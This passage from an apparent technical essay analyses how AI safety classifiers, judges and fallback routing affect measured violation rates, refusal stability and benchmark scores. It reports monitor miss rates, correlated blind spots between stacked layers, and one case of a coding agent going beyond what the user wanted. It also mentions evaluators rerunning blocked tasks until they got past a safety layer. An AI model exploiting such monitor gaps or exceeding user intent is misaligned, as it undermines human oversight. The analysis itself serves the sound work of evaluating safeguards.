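The violation rate also doesn't show how much each component contributes. A rate of 0.5% could come from a model that violates policy 10% of the time behind a classifier that catches 95% of violations, or from a model that violates policy 1% of the time behind a classifier that catches half. If a new model violates policy twice as often but its new classifier misses half as large a share of violations, the score stays the same. Users of the whole system may not mind, but anyone who runs the new model without a classifier will encounter twice as many violations as with the old one. Refusal rates have the same problem. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that the share of refusals credited to a guardrail that actually came from it ranged from 0% to 99% across settings that would look identical in a results table.

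Testers who know the rate for each component can still get the combined rate wrong. The formula v = m(1 − c) is exact only if c is the share of this model's violations on these prompts that the classifier catches. Testers often have a catch rate from some other test, and using it in the formula assumes that the classifier does equally well on prompts where the model fails and prompts where it doesn't.

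Suppose half of the prompts are plain and half are ambiguous. On the plain ones the model violates policy 2% of the time and the classifier would catch 99% of violations. On the ambiguous ones the figures are 18% and 91%. The averages are again 10% and 95%, so multiplying them gives 0.5%. The true rate is 0.82%, because most of the violations occur where the classifier is weakest. In general,

v = m̄(1 − c̄) − Cov(mᵢ, cᵢ),

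where m̄ and c̄ are averages over the prompts and the covariance is negative when the same prompts are hard for both components.

Multiplying error rates can still work well. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the small model alone answered 349 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the filter blocked 517. Multiplying the model's answer rate by the filter's miss rate predicts two answers from the combined system, and there were two. On 200 harmful prompts from another set, XSTest, the same calculation predicts 17 answers, and there were 15. But the filter blocked 99.4% of the first set and 90.5% of the second, so the block rate from one would have been badly wrong for the other. Some answers were also harmless. When one of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts, six were safe.

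Miss rates also differ between synthetic and real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second sample is small and covers a different kind of misbehaviour, but it is closer to real use.

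The assumption of independence matters most when a developer stacks several safety layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses this approach, known as defence in depth, which can keep a system safe even when some protections fail. It works well only if the protections don't fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested that condition on 560 agent actions that a safety layer should block, using a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models as classifiers. The table counts an action as caught if the layer referred it to a human.

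| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two language models were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers by Yang's measure. Using models from different companies helped little. This is consistent with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. Some cases may be hard for every model. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method.

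The rules and the language models showed no detectable correlation, but there was too little data to establish that they were independent. Independence also isn't enough to make a layer useful. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud-computing cases they hadn't been written for. Yang's test didn't include an attacker who adapted to the layers, so it can't show how well the pairs would work against one.

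Shared errors between the classifier and the judge may do more damage, because both are often language models reading the same text. In Yang's second pair, each model missed 59 dangerous actions, including 29 that both missed. If one had been the classifier and the other the judge, the judge would have caught only 51% of the violations that got past the classifier, although it caught 89% overall. With a judge sensitivity of 51%, the measured rate in the worked example falls from 1.4% to 1.25%. A tester who then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with the original 90% would get 0.28%, just over half the true rate. To avoid this, a tester has to measure the judge's sensitivity on violations that the classifier let through, which are the hardest to collect because they are the scarcest.

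### Agents that face a check at every step

The premise that errors accumulate is most persuasive for agents, because a safety layer may check every action in a long task. If each check has a false-positive rate α and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K steps is

1 − (1 − α)ᴷ,

as *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) sets out. At a 1% rate per step, 63% of harmless 100-step tasks would be interrupted. At 0.1%, about 10% would.

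Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent has a false-positive rate of 0.4% on real traffic. By this formula, 33% of tasks with 100 checked actions would include a false alarm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial. This is compatible with the formula, since many routine actions never reach the classifier and Anthropic doesn't give the number of checks per session. Some of the denials were also presumably justified. If errors are independent, 26 checked actions per session would be enough to produce a false alarm in 10% of sessions.

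Steps in the same task usually resemble each other, though, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose 10% of tasks involve security work and have a 10% false-positive rate per step, while the rest have none. The average is still 1% per step, but only the security tasks have false alarms, so the share of 100-step tasks with at least one is 10% instead of 63%. In the extreme case, where the classifier flags every step of 1% of tasks and no step of any other, the share is 1%. If steps within each task are independent, the share is the average of 1 − (1 − αᵢ)ᴷ over tasks, where αᵢ is the false-positive rate per step for task i. This average is never higher than the share the formula gives for the average rate.

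Such correlation also makes a test's results easier to reproduce. With independent errors at 1% per step, two runs of the same 100-step task would disagree 46% of the time about whether there was a false alarm. In the security example, they would almost never disagree, because nearly every run of a security task would have a false alarm. The same users would get the false alarms each time, but an engineer could find the cause.

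Correlation has the opposite effect, making stopped tasks more common, if a single flag doesn't end the task. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent can try something else, and the system stops it only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If false positives were independent at 0.4% per step, about six in a million 100-step tasks would reach three in a row. But an agent whose action was just blocked may well try something similar. If the chance of a flag were 0.4% after an allowed action and 50% after a blocked one, about 9% of tasks would reach three in a row. A tester therefore can't work out how often tasks will stop from the per-step rate alone.

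Research on why agents fail at long tasks has the same problem. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per unit of task length, so its success rate declines exponentially as tasks get longer. In 2026, Ord concluded that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant chance of failure, can produce the same success rates as a falling chance would, so researchers can't use success rates by task length to distinguish the two explanations.

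Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether failures are independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of agent tests by METR, a research organisation, in which the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. The analysis covered failures at the task, but the same method would work for interruptions by a safety layer. Runs launched together can also agree because they share servers, so Zhao recommends comparing runs from different batches.

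## How often safety verdicts change when the same test is repeated

Researchers have measured how often individual verdicts change for models, judges and a few safety classifiers. Their headline figures range from 0.2% to 28% of items, partly because they count changes differently. Counting every prompt whose verdict differed at least once in 20 runs gives a higher figure than comparing two runs, even on the same system. The useful figure for someone repeating a test is the share of verdicts that change from one run to the next.

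### Refusals by the model

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts from two standard sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 answers.

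Testers normally keep to one temperature, so the results for each temperature are more informative. The table's second column gives the average for the four models. The last two columns cover only one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge. They show how often the label from one answer, or the majority label from three, matched the majority label from all five answers.

| Temperature | Prompts with more than one label in five answers | One answer matches the majority | Three answers match the majority |
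|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Labels changed more at higher temperatures, but some changed even at temperature zero, where rounding and the judge are the likely causes. The second column counts prompts where any of the five answers changed label, and its figures also imply limits on how often two runs disagree. Five answers form ten pairs, and even a single odd answer makes four of those pairs disagree. At temperature 1.0, two runs must therefore disagree on at least 0.4 × 19.4%, or about 8%, of prompts. Two answers can disagree only if at least one lacks the most common label for that prompt. On average 5.8% of answers lacked it, so two runs can disagree on at most twice that, or about 12%, of prompts. The same reasoning gives 3% to 5% at temperature zero.

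Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is enough at temperature zero, but recommends three at low temperatures, more at high ones and ten when a test mixes temperatures. In the mixed case, a single answer differed from the majority label for 7.5% of prompts. The true error rate is probably higher, because Larsen counted that answer when working out the majority. A majority is also an odd standard for safety, because a model that complies with a harmful request in nine of 20 answers counts as refusing.

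Much of the instability came from prompts about copyrighted material. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. A test with no copyright prompts could therefore be much steadier. The choice of labels also matters. On average, 24.9% of prompts changed label across the 20 answers. The average fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when it counted as compliance.

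Testing a prompt only a few times can miss rare failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave about 225 prompts based on the AIR-BENCH safety benchmark to four models, including GPT-4o. With three answers per prompt at temperature zero, 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Prompts that had looked safe often failed occasionally in these larger samples. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, and several models changed rank.

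The first of these findings follows from arithmetic. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three trials in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. Shallow tests mainly misidentify which prompts are at risk. With three answers per prompt, most prompts like this one show no failures and a few show a failure rate of a third or more, so the average over many prompts is still about right. Broadwater's further claim that shallow tests systematically underestimate how often failures occur therefore doesn't follow.

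The changes in ranking are harder to interpret because some models may have moved when the measure changed. Broadwater's shallow score grades prompts on a three-level scale, while the deeper test counts failures per answer, and Broadwater acknowledges that the two aren't equivalent.

### Grading by a judge

Some of the changes Larsen counted came from the judge, which ran at its provider's default temperature of 1.0. Among prompts where a model wrote exactly the same answer five times at temperature zero, the judge gave mixed labels for one of 643 with Llama 3.1 8B but nine of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. A tester who measures a judge's noise on one model therefore can't assume it will be the same on another.

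Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes verdicts change less often, but how much less depends on the items. In Tamba's test of borderline items, the verdicts on one or two of seven still changed under greedy decoding. The test covered 690 calls across two providers and three model tiers, but only a handful of items.

*The Safety Operator* (2026) found almost no variation in repeated verdicts. Its judge, a frontier model at temperature zero, decided five times whether each answer blocked or allowed the request. All five verdicts agreed in 99.79% of cases. Disagreement was about ten times as common on harmful prompts (0.38%) as on harmless ones (0.04%).

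The two results are compatible. If 1% of the items in an ordinary test were as borderline as Tamba's, and two in seven of those changed, about 0.3% of all items would change. The judge in *The Safety Operator* also had an easier task than many safety judges, since it only had to recognise a refusal and not assess how harmful an answer was.

Judges are less consistent at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. The average of repeated scores can still be useful. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 answers for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread in an answer's scores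 rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores matched the intended order of the answers equally well at every temperature, with a correlation of about 0.88. A single score at temperature 1 would presumably match that order less well than an average of five.

In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical AI, GPT-4.1 graded the same full set of answers on two different days, both times at temperature zero. Some individual comparisons changed between win, tie and loss, but the overall conclusions held. The order of the 13 error types was similar but not identical.

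Testers can't always choose a low temperature. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had several OpenAI models grade the homework of 23 students five times. With GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, 65% of students got the same total every time. With GPT-5, which didn't allow a temperature below 1, only 13% did. The paper links the gap to temperature, but the models also differ in other ways. It is also harder to repeat the exact total for a whole assignment than a pass or fail on one item, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a safety verdict would change.

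### Verdicts of safety classifiers

Few researchers have repeated a test on a deployed safety classifier and reported how many verdicts changed. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, did so for Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that checks messages on online platforms for fraud, bullying and other harms. Tuzhykov sent 2,332 synthetic messages to the same release three times on one day. The decision changed for 74 of them, or 3.2%. Each of these yes-or-no decisions split two to one, so two of the three pairs of runs disagreed on it. On average, two runs disagreed on about 2.1% of messages.

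Many of the harmless messages closely resembled harmful ones, so the figure might be lower in ordinary traffic. The study is also limited as evidence about safety layers because a software company commissioned it as an independent assessment of the platform, and because the service screens messages between people, not requests to a language model.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested classifiers that developers can place around a language model, including OpenAI's moderation service, Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 4. They also tested general-purpose models instructed to do the same job. They ran nearly all the systems five times on 1,400 requests and 1,300 request-answer pairs, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Across 45 combinations of system and test set, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points. OpenAI's service detected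 74.1% of harmful requests, with a run-to-run margin of ±0.1 points.

These classifiers were very steady, but the researchers deliberately left out borderline items, where rounding and sampling are most likely to change a verdict, and tested only clear-cut ones. They ran only once a separate test on requests designed to get past safeguards, and they warn that its results may vary more. They also left out the classifiers that Anthropic runs around its own models, because other developers can't normally use them separately. Nobody outside the frontier companies appears to have published a test that runs fixed texts repeatedly through those companies' built-in classifiers and counts the changed verdicts.

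*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests three times on five models that judge whether an agent's next action is safe. It used greedy decoding and restarted the server and evaluation software before each run, so the runs did not share a session. The standard deviations of accuracy and of F1, a score that combines missed detections and false alarms, were all below one percentage point.

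The same paper reports much higher flip rates for single actions, up to 8.9%. These probably come from a different set-up, because AgentDoG, one of the models, has a flip rate of 6.3% on safe actions, yet its accuracy in the restarted runs had a standard deviation of 0.07 points on one benchmark and zero on the other. Models that blocked too many safe actions changed their verdicts mostly on safe actions, and models that missed too many unsafe actions changed them mostly on unsafe ones. A test for false positives is therefore likely to be noisiest on the classifiers that produce the most false positives.

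### Why averages stay stable when single verdicts change

Larsen's changing labels and the steady accuracies in *StepGuard* don't contradict each other, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a test has n items and a share f of the verdicts changes between two runs. If the changes are independent and equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of

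√(f/n).

If the verdicts on 100 of 1,000 prompts change when a test is repeated, the number of refusals typically changes by about √100 = 10, which moves the published score by only one percentage point.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many verdicts changed in studies that report only averages. If σ is the standard deviation of the rate in a single run, then f = 2nσ². The least steady model in *StepGuard*'s restarted runs had a σ of 0.77 points on a benchmark of 416 actions, which suggests that about 5% of verdicts changed between two runs. The least steady system in *BELLS-O* had a σ of 0.74 points on about 1,300 items, which suggests that 14% changed. For OpenAI's moderation service, the margin of ±0.1 points suggests only about two changes in 1,100 harmful requests. These estimates are imprecise because they come from three or five runs, but they show that many verdicts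 can change even when the standard deviation is below one point.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out less well in small groups. About 49 of the 2,332 decisions in Tuzhykov's test changed between any two runs, which should move the overall share of flagged messages by only about 0.3 points. But the detection rate for a single type of harm in English moved by up to 3.4 points, because each type had only about 120 harmful English messages and four changed decisions were enough to move the rate that far.

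It also fails when the changes have a common cause. If something pushes all the borderline verdicts towards refusal at once, the changes don't cancel out, and the average moves by the full amount. Even without such a cause, an average may vary too much for the comparison a tester wants to make. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran a safety benchmark five times on the same model at temperature 0.7. The model's average harmfulness scores varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could affect a researcher's conclusions.

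### Variation that a rerun doesn't show

A rerun keeps the prompts and set-up the same. When another team builds its own version of a test, differences in both can matter far more than run-to-run noise. In *BELLS-O*, the run-to-run margin for OpenAI's moderation service was ±0.1 points, but the uncertainty from having only 1,100 harmful requests gave a range of 71.4% to 76.6%. A team that wrote its own requests of the same kind could easily get a result two points away from the original, even with the same, almost perfectly repeatable classifier.

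Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, describe this problem throughout research on attacks and defences. Commonly used sets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers test as few as 40 of them, often with little explanation of the choice. If 75 of 150 prompts get a harmful answer, the 95% interval for the true rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. That interval assumes a deterministic model, so sampling adds further uncertainty.

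Small choices in the set-up also change the score. When the researchers ran one attack on one model with several reasonable combinations of prompt template, number format and filtering, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. They also compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that the success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. A team that changes the judge can therefore get a different ranking of models without rerunning any of them.

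Beyer and colleagues also criticise greedy decoding, which most studies in this field use. It makes a test easier to repeat, but chatbot users usually get sampled answers. A model that refuses every prompt under greedy decoding may still comply sometimes in actual use, so a highly repeatable score can understate the risk.

They also set out the case for small tests: academic teams can afford them, a large effect can show up in as few as 50 prompts, and machine learning has made progress before with flawed benchmarks. This defence is reasonable when testing whether a new method works at all, but weaker for a regression test, because the difference between two versions of the same system may be only a point or two.

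### From small open models to current systems

Larsen's percentages are not good estimates for today's frontier systems. All four models are small, and Larsen says that larger or closed ones may behave differently. Broadwater's test included GPT-4o, but that model is now old. Neither study put a separate safety classifier around the models, and one would catch many of Larsen's prompts because they are openly harmful. The classifier that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested blocked 99.4% of AdvBench. If a classifier blocks a prompt every time, the user gets the same outcome even if the model behind it would have responded inconsistently.

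Verdicts could be less stable in current models that always sample, because these can't be run at temperature zero, where Larsen found stable verdicts. In *BELLS-O*, GPT-5.2 ran at its provider's default sampling settings and had a run-to-run margin of ±0.6 points on harmful requests, against ±0.1 for OpenAI's moderation service. By the formula above, about 5% of GPT-5.2's verdicts on those requests changed between two runs, even though every item was clear-cut. GPT-5-nano, also at default settings, had a margin of ±0.2 points, which corresponds to less than 1%, so sampling can evidently affect two models from the same company very differently.

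Verdict changes tend to cluster on difficult items, and this pattern is more likely to hold in other tests than any of the percentages. Larsen found it with copyright requests, *The Safety Operator* with harmful prompts, and Zheng and colleagues with the type of action that each model judged least accurately. A false-positive test of harmless security questions would consist largely of difficult items, so its verdicts would probably change more often than those in *BELLS-O*. To estimate how much more often, someone would need to repeat such a test on a current deployed system and publish the verdict for each item.

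## What a score measures when the safety layer hands requests to another model

A test of Claude Fable 5 may include answers from a different model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in June 2026. They have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but different safeguards, so comparing their scores is close to a natural experiment on how a safety layer affects an evaluation.

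The experiment has some flaws. For its system card, a developer's report of its tests of a new model, Anthropic (2026) decided case by case which of the two to test, so many benchmarks have a score for only one. Random sampling also makes any two runs differ a little. Finally, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards but lifts only some of them for customers, so the name "Mythos 5" covers more than one setup.

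### What happens to a flagged request

Whether a flagged request goes to another model depends on the route it took. The table gives the arrangement for Fable 5 at launch.

| Route | Who answers a flagged request | How the tester can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model, at launch Claude Opus 4.8 | The app names the model |
| API, default settings | Nobody | The refusal states a category |
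| API, with server-side fallback switched on | A designated fallback model | The response records the switch |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model, with no way to turn this off | The session log contains an event |

People using the apps see the switch, but an evaluation harness can miss it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find which model had done each task.

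A harness can also miss refusals. In MemClaw's *PeerRank · Run "July25"* (2026), a test in which models grade each other's answers, four of Fable's 100 answers were blank. The API logged them as successes, and the judges graded the empty text. Fable finished third with 8.11 points, and Kimi K3 finished second with 8.17. If the score is an average over all 100 answers and no blank earned more than one point, Fable's other 96 answers averaged at least 8.4, which would have put it second.

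Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Benchmarks tend to contain more science and security work than ordinary sessions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, evaluators reported a rate of about 35%.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same benchmarks

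Anthropic's scores for Fable 5 include the answers Opus 4.8 gave in its place. The table shows benchmarks with scores for both Fable and Mythos, covering software repair (SWE-bench), computer use (OSWorld), office and business tools (Toolathlon) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench).

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
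| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Toolathlon | 61.7% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On the first four, the safeguards barely changed the average. Anthropic ran Toolathlon's 108 tasks three times, so the results also show how consistent each model was. Mythos passed some runs and failed others on nine tasks, and Fable did so on 14. A classifier that intervenes in only some runs could produce Fable's higher count, but a difference of five tasks could easily be chance.

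Terminal-Bench is the exception. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a safety refusal handed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. If r is the share of trials rerouted, b the score the main model would have earned on them and w the score they actually earned, the safeguards lower the overall score by

r(b − w).

A drop of 3.7 points with r = 0.209 means that rerouted trials lost about 18 points on average. Yet across the whole benchmark, Mythos beat Opus 4.8 by only 5.3 points. The classifier may have flagged the tasks on which Mythos has its largest lead, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task. Chance may also explain part of the difference. If each model had 445 trials, the standard error of the 3.7-point gap could be as high as 2.3 points, which would give the 18-point estimate a standard error of about 11 points.

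Fable also scored lower than Mythos on LAB-Bench FigQA, a set of questions about figures from biology papers. Anthropic attributes this to classifiers that flagged the images, not to a decline in the model's vision. Someone who had only Fable's score could easily have underestimated how well the model reads figures.

Anthropic published no ProgramBench score for Fable because Fable's cyber classifiers block that kind of task, which is to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Over one to five episodes, Mythos passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests and Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%. 机器之心's *交白卷也排第一？* ("Can a blank exam paper come first?", 2026) reports that Fable refused all 200 tasks. The benchmark's leaderboard still listed Fable first, based on its results elsewhere, and critics objected that a model that refuses every task should score zero. First place was a reasonable guess about the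 underlying model, since Mythos beat Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's test, but nobody using Fable could have obtained that performance.

### Three ways to score a rerouted task

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, the safety layer reroutes 20 to a fallback model. The main model passes 70 of the 80 tasks it answers, and the fallback model passes 8 of its 20. The score depends on how the tester handles the rerouted tasks.

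| Treatment of rerouted tasks | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70/100 | 70% | How often does the named model deliver a correct answer? |
| Leave them out | 70/80 | 87.5% | How well does the model do on tasks the safety layer lets through? |
| Score the answer served | 78/100 | 78% | How often does a user with fallback get a correct answer? |

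In the ordinary sense of the name, people are using "Fable 5" whether they go through the API or the app. But a programmer who uses the API with default settings would get a correct answer 70% of the time, while someone who gives the same tasks to the app would get one 78% of the time.

None of these scores tells us how well the main model would do without safeguards. Depending on how it handled the 20 flagged tasks, that score could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Leaving the flagged tasks out gives the right answer only if the model would pass them at the same rate as the others. If they are harder and the model would pass 12 of the 20, its true score is 82%, and exclusion overstates it by 5.5 points. In general the overstatement is

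r(a − b),

where a is the model's pass rate on the tasks it answered and b is the rate it would have had on the flagged ones.

Flagged tasks may well be harder than the others, because a classifier for advanced biology or cybersecurity tends to select specialist work. A tester can check this without access to the bare model by giving every task to a third model that no safety layer interrupts. If that model also does worse on the flagged tasks, they are probably harder in general.

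Excluding rerouted tasks also causes trouble in a regression test, because changing the classifier changes which tasks are scored. Suppose the company relaxes the classifier so that it flags only ten tasks. The main model passes six of the ten tasks it can now answer, and the fallback passes four of the ten still flagged. The score rises from 70% to 76% if reroutes count as failures, and from 78% to 80% if the served answer is scored. If rerouted tasks are excluded, the score falls from 87.5% to 84.4%, even though the main model is the same and users get more correct answers.

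The choice of rule also affects how well a score repeats. Suppose a borderline task goes to the fallback model in only some runs, and both models can solve it. The task passes every time if the served answer is scored, but only in some runs if reroutes count as failures. Scoring served answers therefore gives a steadier score where the two models perform equally well, but it hides variation in the classifier's decisions.

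### How outside evaluators scored Fable 5

Outside evaluators used different rules. Artificial Analysis scored the answers served, and Fable came first in its index with 64.9. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable fell from second place to 94th.

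The difference of 37.6 points is the share of GPQA questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable must have refused at least that many. With refusals excluded, Fable would therefore have scored at least 89%. Anthropic reported a score of 94.1% for Mythos on the same benchmark. Having Opus 4.8 answer in Fable's place lowered accuracy very little here because Opus 4.8 is also good at these questions, but a customer without fallback would have found Fable much worse than many older models.

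Agents' Last Exam had a different outcome. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without interruption, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. Fable's composite pass rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% overall for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 did about as well on all the tasks as on those that Fable completed alone. That suggests the diverted tasks weren't much harder in general, so excluding them probably introduced little bias on this benchmark. The result doesn't support a general rule that flagged tasks are harder, though the classifier may still select tasks that are hard for one particular model.

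The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, pass rates of 22.8% and 17.6% would average 21.0%, a point below the reported composite. The evaluators' retries may be part of the reason. According to a leaderboard note reported by 机器之心, they reran tasks that met access restrictions until the tasks went through. This is in effect a different scoring rule. If a safety layer blocks a task in half of all runs, an evaluator who allows up to five attempts will get past it 97% of the time, compared with 50% for a user who tries once.

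Anthropic handled flagged requests differently depending on what it was testing. For a chart of cyber tests in its launch announcement, it ran Fable in a mode that blocked flagged requests without falling back, and Fable made no progress. In the system card's summary of cyber tests, Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering the flagged requests. It makes sense to block requests when testing the classifier and to allow fallback when testing what users can do with the product. But someone who compared the two results without knowing how flagged requests were handled might think they contradicted each other.

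### The July re-release

Anthropic suspended access to both models in June. It brought Fable back on 1 July with an additional cybersecurity classifier, and some benchmark scores fell sharply. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the results on two of the company's benchmarks, APEX-SWE for software engineering and APEX-Agents for professional-services work.

| Test | June | July |
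|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

About nine tenths of the overall loss came from Observability, in which a model has to find faults using records from running software. Mercor says the re-release "seems to struggle with diagnosis", but it also reports that the new classifier flags more harmless debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. This rerouting would lower Observability scores even if the main model diagnosed faults as well as before.

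APEX-Agents helps distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic had served a generally weaker model under the same name, the APEX-Agents score should have fallen too, but it hardly changed. This is good evidence against a large general decline in the model, though it can't rule out a small decline or one confined to debugging. To rule those out, Mercor would need separate scores for the Observability tasks that the main model answered itself.

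The debugging score on BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, fell much further, from 86.2 to 25.9. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) gives the common explanation that only three of the 12 tasks reached Fable and the benchmark counted every rerouted task as zero. This can't be the full explanation if the tasks have equal weight, because three perfect scores and nine zeros average only 25.0, and three scores at the June average would give only 21.6. Either the three tasks carried more weight than the others, or some of the other nine earned points.

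The scoring rule probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks' results. Mercor's July score appears to include the work of Opus 4.8, which scores 45.3% on APEX-SWE alone. On BridgeBench, a rerouted request reportedly scored zero even if Opus 4.8 solved the task. The benchmarks also use different tasks, so it isn't possible to say how much of the 60-point drop would have remained if BridgeBench had scored Opus 4.8's answers.

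Saxton calls most of the collapse a "routing artefact". That fairly describes the model, but a programmer using the API without fallback gets nothing from a blocked request. The small number of tasks is another reason for caution, since each of the 12 equally weighted tasks is worth 8.3 points. BridgeBench had also drawn criticism for an earlier comparison. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized*, BridgeBench reported a fall from 83.3% to 68.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the tasks common to both, the scores barely changed.

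### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic released another pair of models with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their *System Card* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 trials, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990.

The 5.1-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The card reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points, about what one would expect if every trial were independent, so the gap is roughly two standard errors of the difference. The true uncertainty is probably smaller for a comparison on the same 66 tasks, because the reported errors also include differences in difficulty between tasks.

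*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes a footnote on the launch page that attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic ran the test with older classifiers than customers got at launch. If so, 55.8% describes neither the bare model nor the product that went on sale, whose classifiers, by paddo's account of the launch, make 60% fewer false positives on cyber requests.

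Paddo also argues that Terminal-Bench 4.0 contains no cybersecurity tasks, since it covers subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology. Anthropic says only that the benchmark emphasises these subjects, so a few tasks might legitimately resemble security work. But by calling the safeguards "less precise", Anthropic largely concedes that they interfered with harmless tasks.

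For the previous generation, the safeguards' effect on the score was about as large as the difference between two testers' scores for the same model. Anthropic measured about 45% for Mythos 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5 on this benchmark. The public leaderboard gives Fable 5 a score of 44.5%, based on five trials per task. An outsider who compared that figure with Anthropic's score for Mythos 5 would have concluded that the safeguards had almost no effect.

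Anthropic used a harsher rule for some other tests in September. The AI company Vellum points out that Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 scored zero on any OSWorld 2.0 task where their safeguards intervened. The same rule applied to AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. In June, Anthropic's scores for Fable had included Opus 4.8's answers, so anyone comparing Fable's results over time has to check the scoring rule as well as the benchmark version.

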